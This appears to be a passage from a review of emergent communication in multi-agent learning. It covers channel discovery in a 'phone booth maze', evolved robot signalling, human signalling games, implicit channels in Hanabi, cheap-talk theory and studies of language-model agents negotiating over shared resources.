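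The comparison with the baselines shows little about how to learn a code. The OBL baseline is designed not to form one, just as the OBL agents in the game with Alice and Bob never used the bulb. The other baselines never learned to go to the booth, so they had no chance to learn a code. CTDUL also had the simulator's measure of influence, which none of the baselines used.

A fairer comparison for CTDUL would be DIAL combined with the hand-made bonus for reaching the booths. Lo and colleagues used that bonus when they studied the sender's choices in the booth and between booths, but they report no task rewards for it and no run that combined it with DIAL. This combination might do nearly as well as CTDUL in the single-booth maze, since the bonus was enough to get agents to the channel. Its sender would probably give fewer hints at first, because the bonus also rewards standing still. Without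 this run, it is unclear how much of CTDUL's success depends on mutual information and how much on having any reward for going to the right place.

### When the channel is always open

Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, studied only the second half of the problem, agreeing on a code, with 25 seeds for each condition in their main comparison. Their agents can send one of four symbols (2 bits) at every step and from anywhere. They conclude that their learners fail at "discovery", by which they mean finding a code. In Lo and colleagues' terms, this is a failure of utilization, because the agents have no channel to find.

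In their partly coupled task, two robot arms carry a bar to one of four targets. Only one arm's controller observes the target, and the other controller can't observe the bar or its partner. Chauhan and Bera compared learned senders with a scripted one that always names the target's sector:

| Sender | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scripted | 0.936 |
| Learned, with a trained listener | 0.857 |
| Learned with RIAL | 0.691 |
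| Learned | 0.562 |
| Silent | 0.494 |

The scripted sender shows that 2 bits are enough. The learned sender also had four symbols, but did not do significantly better than silence. It was trained with a variant of DIAL that rounds each message to the nearest entry in a learned list of four. RIAL, the simpler method, did better and clearly beat silence, though it remained well below the scripted sender. So DIAL's richer feedback doesn't guarantee a good code, and Lo and colleagues' success with it may be partly due to the simplicity of their task.

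For the second row of the table, Chauhan and Bera started from agents that had trained with the scripted sender. The listener already responded to a code, but the sender had never chosen a message. The $p$–$q$ example suggests why this should help. If $q$ is close to 1, every increase in $p$ raises the reward, so the sender can learn by itself. Success rose on 16 of the 25 seeds, fell on 2 and stayed the same on 7.

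But besides the listener, the agents also inherited the motor skills of both arms and the network that estimates future rewards, and their 15 million training steps came on top of 15 million from the earlier run. Chauhan and Bera acknowledge that this inflates the gain. They argue that the test still shows that the channel can carry a good code and that the code survives further training, so the obstacle is finding one. That argument is reasonable, but the original learners may just have needed more time. Chauhan and Bera did not test longer runs, and they mention a channel that looked like a failure at a success rate of 0.38 but reached 0.98 by 13 million steps. A run of 30 million steps from scratch would be a useful control.

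Their uncoupled task is closer to the phone booth maze. An aerial vehicle observes which of four sectors contains a goal, and a ground vehicle has to drive there. As in the maze, the second agent can get this information only through the message. The learned sender succeeded 98.3% of the time, almost as often as the scripted sender, which succeeded 99.9% of the time. This result makes it more plausible that DIAL can form a code in the maze once both agents are in their booths. It also suggests that the maze may be a poor guide to tasks like the one with the two arms, where the agents affect each other physically as well as through messages.

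The successful codes worked only between partners that had trained together. When Chauhan and Bera paired senders and receivers from different runs of the uncoupled task, the success rate fell from 0.980 to 0.144. A scripted driver that guesses a sector without receiving any messages did better, with a success rate of 0.242. Renaming the symbols to match the new partner's code as well as possible closed less than a quarter of the gap. One likely reason is that the symbols carried about as much information about which way the vehicle had to steer as about the goal's sector, rather than each standing for one sector.

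The maze has only two perfect codes. If separately trained pairs adopted each code half the time, a sender and a receiver from different pairs would earn 1 in the same test when their codes matched and −0.5 when they didn't. They would average 0.25, the same as by guessing.

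## What this adds to emergent communication and cooperative AI

Research on emergent communication usually starts with a channel already in place, so agents only have to learn a code, as in the experiments of Foerster and colleagues. Lo and colleagues don't guarantee that messages get through, but they keep messages separate from other actions. An older line of work also removes that separation, so agents have only ordinary movements and must use some of them as signals.

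### Robots with only wheels and sensors

Quinn (2001), in *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels*, objected that simulations with a ready-made channel can't explain how communication begins. A signal and the response to it are each useless without the other. In nature, one of them may already exist for another reason. Quinn's example is a water mite whose females respond to vibrations in the water to find prey. Males may have come to exploit this response by shaking their legs during courtship.

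Signals in the earlier simulations had no use except signalling, so the receiver couldn't first learn to react to them for some other reason. The same is true of hints in the phone booth maze.

Quinn simulated pairs of cylindrical robots, each with eight infrared sensors that reach just under 5 cm. A pair had ten seconds to move 25 cm without colliding or losing contact. One robot had to lead and the other follow, but neither was assigned a role, and neither could sense which way the other was facing. Quinn evolved the robots' neural networks for 2,000 generations, and 27 of 30 runs produced robots that solved the task.

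In the run that Quinn analysed most closely, both robots turn until they are almost facing each other. The first to line up moves close to its partner and rocks back and forth. If the partner senses this while still turning, it backs away once it has lined up, and the first robot follows. Quinn interprets the rocking as a signal that determines which robot leads.

The response to this signal evolved from behaviour that had other uses. Early robots drove straight ahead, and their descendants evolved to avoid collisions, which left some pairs stuck face to face. By generation 110, some robots backed away after staying close to another robot for a while, which freed the pair. Later robots evolved movements that made this response more likely.

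About ten years later, Arranz, Noble and Silverman repeated the experiment in *The origins of communication revisited*, with different sensors and with simple rules in place of neural networks. Similar behaviour evolved, but they doubted that it was communication. They compared it to a driver who comes to pick someone up, finds nobody outside and keeps circling the block. If the passenger sees the car go by and comes out, the two have coordinated, but the driver hasn't signalled. Honking three times would be a signal, but the robots' rocking may be more like the circling.

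Arranz and colleagues looked for signs that evolution had exaggerated the rocking to make it easier to notice. They ran 17 further sets of 30 runs, adding sensor noise and up to two bits of memory. Some robots with memory took two steps forward and two back instead of one each way, but there was no general trend, and these runs were not among the most successful. The researchers conclude that the behaviour is "at best a borderline case of true signalling", and they have the same doubt about Quinn's robots.

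They suspect that the robots have too little to communicate about, and recommend tasks in which agents must refer to distant objects. The phone booth maze is such a task, and a team that does better than guessing must have passed information between the rooms. This makes communication much easier to identify than in Quinn's task, but only because the designer has told the agents which actions are signals.

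### People who had to invent a signal

*Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication* (Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie, 2009) studies how people recognize that a movement is a signal. In its embodied communication game, two players on networked computers each move a stick figure around their own box of four squares. Each square is randomly red, blue, green or yellow. Both players can see both figures move, but each sees only the colours in their own box. At least one colour always appears in both boxes, and the players score a point if they finish on the same colour. A pair's final score is the most points it scored in a row, so occasional lucky guesses don't help much.

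Seven of the 12 pairs managed to communicate within the 40-minute session, with final scores from 14 to 83. The other five scored at most 7. Five of the successful pairs began with a default colour, usually red, which both players chose whenever they had it. A player without red would do something odd, such as moving back and forth along one side of the box. The partner noticed because a player with red would have gone straight to it. At first the movement meant only "no red", but with repetition it came to stand for a second colour.

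In another version of the game, the colour a pair had just scored on was never available to both players in the next round. Sticking to a default colour no longer worked, and only 2 of 12 pairs succeeded. Across both versions, players in 17 pairs tried to signal. Of these, all 6 pairs that already had a default colour went on to communicate, compared with 3 of the 11 without one.

The samples are small, but the results suggest that shared habits help people recognize a signal. This is compatible with Lo and colleagues' aim of having agents avoid conventions during discovery, because a default colour is a habit about where to go, not a code. But agents trained with off-belief learning treat all past behaviour as random, so an odd movement would not stand out to them. Off-belief learning may therefore suit a maze with marked messages better than a game in which agents have to notice that something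 is a message.

Scott-Phillips and colleagues insist that the channel in their game must be "created rather than found". They think choosing among several ready-made channels would differ little from earlier experiments. The phone booth is a channel that agents find, but the maze adds a difficulty because the sender and receiver have to reach two particular places before either can affect what the other observes. In Scott-Phillips and colleagues' game, players could see each other's every move from the start.

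### Turning game actions into messages

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels*, build a channel out of actions that already exist in a game. The designer picks "scouting" actions, which mainly reveal information. In Hanabi, these are the hints. A hint gives another player information about their cards, but the choice of hint can carry a second message if the players share a code.

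In one version of the method, the training program randomly assigns each message to a scouting action, and the agents then use a variant of DIAL to learn which messages to send. In the other version, the agents first practise with an ordinary open channel. The program then converts their messages into scouting actions, and the agents train further under the real rules.

A trick from puzzles about guessing hat colours lets one action send a separate message to each of several receivers. Suppose every message is a number from 0 to 7, and a player wants to send 3, 6 and 7 to three others. The sum is 16, which leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 8, so the player announces 0. Each receiver can work out the numbers meant for the other two from information they all share. The first subtracts 6 and 7 from 0 to get −13, then adds 16, a multiple of 8, to recover 3.

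With this trick, the agents averaged 24.91 out of 25 in four-player Hanabi, compared with 23.81 for the best earlier learning method that Wang, Chen and colleagues cite. The 24.91 comes from the best of several training runs, and a method that searches ahead during play had already reached 24.96. In a simpler game where players deduce their own hidden digit, the random version of the method needed about 8.6 turns on average, while two standard learners needed about 12.4.

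These results show how much information ordinary actions can carry, but the agents don't discover that hints can serve as a channel. Wang, Chen and colleagues leave the automatic choice of signalling actions to future work. The approaches divide the work between designer and agents as follows:

| Setting | Which actions are signals | Where signals get through | What signals mean |
|---|---|---|---|
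| Usual open channel | Designer decides | Everywhere | Agents learn |
| Phone booth maze | Designer decides | Agents learn | Agents learn |
| Implicit channel in Hanabi | Designer decides | Everywhere | Agents learn |
| Embodied communication game | Players work out | Everywhere | Players work out |
| Wheeled robots | Evolution settles | Within 5 cm, where pairs start | Evolution settles |

In every row, at least one of the first two questions is settled from the start. Lo and colleagues' influence measure could in principle help with both, since it would also lead the sender to a window where the receiver could see its steps. The agents would need a different second stage to learn to use those steps as a code, because DIAL relies on a separate message output.

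### Links that fail and partners worth talking to

Lo and colleagues distinguish between limits on how many states allow communication and limits on how much information each channel can carry. Recent work on these limits mostly builds them into the method.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) deals with links that lose messages. It uses a model of the link, either written by hand or trained in advance, to separate intact messages from lossy ones. Agents receive a bonus when their actions depend on intact messages and a penalty when they depend on lossy ones.

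In one task, *Simple Tag*, agents trained with a perfect channel earned 75.9 on average when the channel stayed perfect, but only 1.5 under the tightest distance limit. Agents trained with the new method, using a crude model that drops a fifth of all messages at random, earned 134.7 and 138.0 in the same two conditions, although the standard deviations were close to 90. Agents did better still when the model used in training matched the test conditions. In another task, under a medium distance limit, such a model raised the average reward from −127.6 to −98.0.

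So agents benefit from knowing where messages get through, which discovery is meant to teach them. If the link depends on distance, the bonus might even draw agents towards places where the link works, as the bonus does in the phone booth maze. The experiments measure only task reward, so it isn't clear whether this happens.

Cheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Interference-Aware K-Step Reachable Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ask which partners are worth talking to. Their agents exchange messages only with others they could reach within $K$ steps, after allowing for interference from opponents. The method keeps a map of obstacles, doors and threats and uses it to find the shortest paths, since two agents on opposite sides of a wall are close in a straight line but may be unable to help each other. In StarCraft battles with dense obstacles, the method's win-rate advantage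 over competing methods ranged from 4.58 to 31.56 times.

This rule suits agents that have to fight side by side. In the phone booth maze, it would forbid the only useful communication, because the sender can never walk to the receiver's room. A team may need messages most when its agents can't meet but can still communicate.

### When interests differ

The agents in the maze share one reward, so the sender has no reason to mislead the receiver. Research on cooperative AI also covers agents whose interests only partly overlap. Dafoe and colleagues' *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists communication as one of four capabilities that matter for cooperation, along with understanding, commitment and institutions.

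Suppose the sender in the maze earned a reward of 1 whenever the receiver took the upper exit, whether or not it was correct. The sender would try to make the receiver go up every time, and the receiver would have no reason to listen. The booths would still work as well as before, so the bonus for influence would still bring both agents to them. DIAL would make little sense, because this sender has no interest in reducing the receiver's errors.

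*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a similar result in a model of conflict. Every type of sender wants the receiver to cooperate more, so free messages carry no information in equilibrium. Even a tiny messaging cost can make messages partly informative if it affects sender types differently.

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) covers the cases in between. In their standard example, the sender knows a number $\theta$, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The receiver picks a number and wants it to equal $\theta$, but the sender wants it to equal $\theta + b$. Each loses the square of the distance between the chosen number and its own target. The sender can credibly say which of a few ranges contains $\theta$, but not its exact value, because the sender would exaggerate if the receiver believed exact reports.

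With two ranges that meet at $a$, the receiver picks the middle of the range it hears, either $a/2$ or $(1+a)/2$. A sender whose number is exactly $a$ must be indifferent between the two, so its target has to lie halfway between them:

$$a + b = \frac{1+2a}{4}, \quad\text{which gives}\quad a = \tfrac12 - 2b.$$

For $b = 0.1$, the ranges meet at 0.3 and the receiver picks 0.15 or 0.65. Its average squared error is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 if it hears nothing. The lower range disappears at $b = \tfrac14$, and only babbling is left at that value and above, as *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) also notes. *Private Languages* (2026) describes how the ranges can become finer and finer as interests converge, until the receiver learns almost everything.

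A neutral mediator can help where direct talk fails. The sender reports to the mediator, who then recommends a number to the receiver. Under the best design, the formula in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* gives an error of 0.0625 at $b = \tfrac14$. The benefit disappears once $b$ reaches one half.

### Language models with a channel and a language

Two studies from 2026 let language models talk before they act. The models already share a language and the experimenters give them a channel, so neither study tests channel discovery. They do show what can still go wrong after agents solve both halves of the maze problem, finding a channel and learning to use it.

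In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of models share a limited pool of resources. Each model had private projects that needed particular combinations, such as three units of wood and two of stone. In each of four rounds, the models sent up to five messages each, then placed their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceeded the supply of any resource, both earned nothing.

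The researchers varied how far the models' goals were compatible by comparing the most the pair could earn together with the sum of what each could earn alone. A ratio of 1 means full compatibility. They compared talking pairs with silent ones:

| Ratio | Efficiency, silent | Efficiency, talking | Orders within supply, silent | Orders within supply, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.0% | 63.2% | 21.8% | 69.5% |
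| 0.8 | 29.0% | 75.3% | 33.0% | 81.2% |
| 1.0 | 56.8% | 87.2% | 61.5% | 91.2% |

Efficiency is the pair's reward as a share of the best possible joint reward. The silent pairs were always two copies of one model, and the figures for talking pairs match the averages for same-model pairs, so the comparison looks fair. Talk helped most when goals conflicted most, but even then only 33.0% of rounds reached the joint optimum, up from 7.5% without talk.

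Each model could find the best allocation when it had all the information and worked alone. Missing information doesn't explain why the models did worse in pairs. When Yao and colleagues showed one pairing both sets of projects in advance, efficiency rose from 79.6% to 85.3%, but the share of optimal rounds fell from 52.9% to 50.0%. The models often didn't keep to their plans. A language model used to review the transcripts flagged abandoned agreements in 41.7% of the rounds where orders exceeded supply.

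Yao and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to trouble forming and carrying out joint plans, but they leave separating misunderstanding from rational defection to future work. Some of the shortfall may well be strategic, because when goals conflict, the joint optimum can give one side much less than the other, and that side may prefer a different deal. The models could have taken turns getting the larger share, but they did so through all four rounds in only 2.2% of cases. Deliberate cheating is a poor explanation for many of the failed rounds, though, because ordering more than agreed risks leaving both sides with nothing.

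Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, tested whether messages make behaviour steadier. They used four small language models (7 to 9 billion parameters) in four games, ranging from the Prisoner's Dilemma to one where the players' interests align. They presented each game in six framings, such as business or international relations, with and without a one-sentence message before each choice. They ran 100 pairs per combination, or 19,200 in total, and each pair played ten rounds.

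Models changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, 71 became significantly steadier and 5 less steady. Two models account for much of the average because they switched more than 90% of the time without messages. Choosing at random with fixed odds would produce a switch at most 50% of the time, so these models were alternating systematically, even in the game where one action is always better.

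Only part of the effect comes from communication. When Lorè and colleagues held the earlier history fixed, the partner's message reduced the expected switching rate by 12.9 percentage points in Qwen, one of these two models, but unrelated text also reduced it by 7.4 points. Players can become steadier without cooperating more, but here steadiness and cooperation rose together. With messages, both players chose the mutually beneficial action more often, and average payoffs increased in all four games.

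### Benefits and risks

Lo and colleagues expect that agents will coordinate better wherever signal quality varies if they can find the best and most reliable places to communicate. They also warn that wider use of multi-agent systems could increase unemployment, for example by replacing warehouse workers, and could advance automated weapons. The ability to discover channels could also encourage attacks on deployed systems through their communication.
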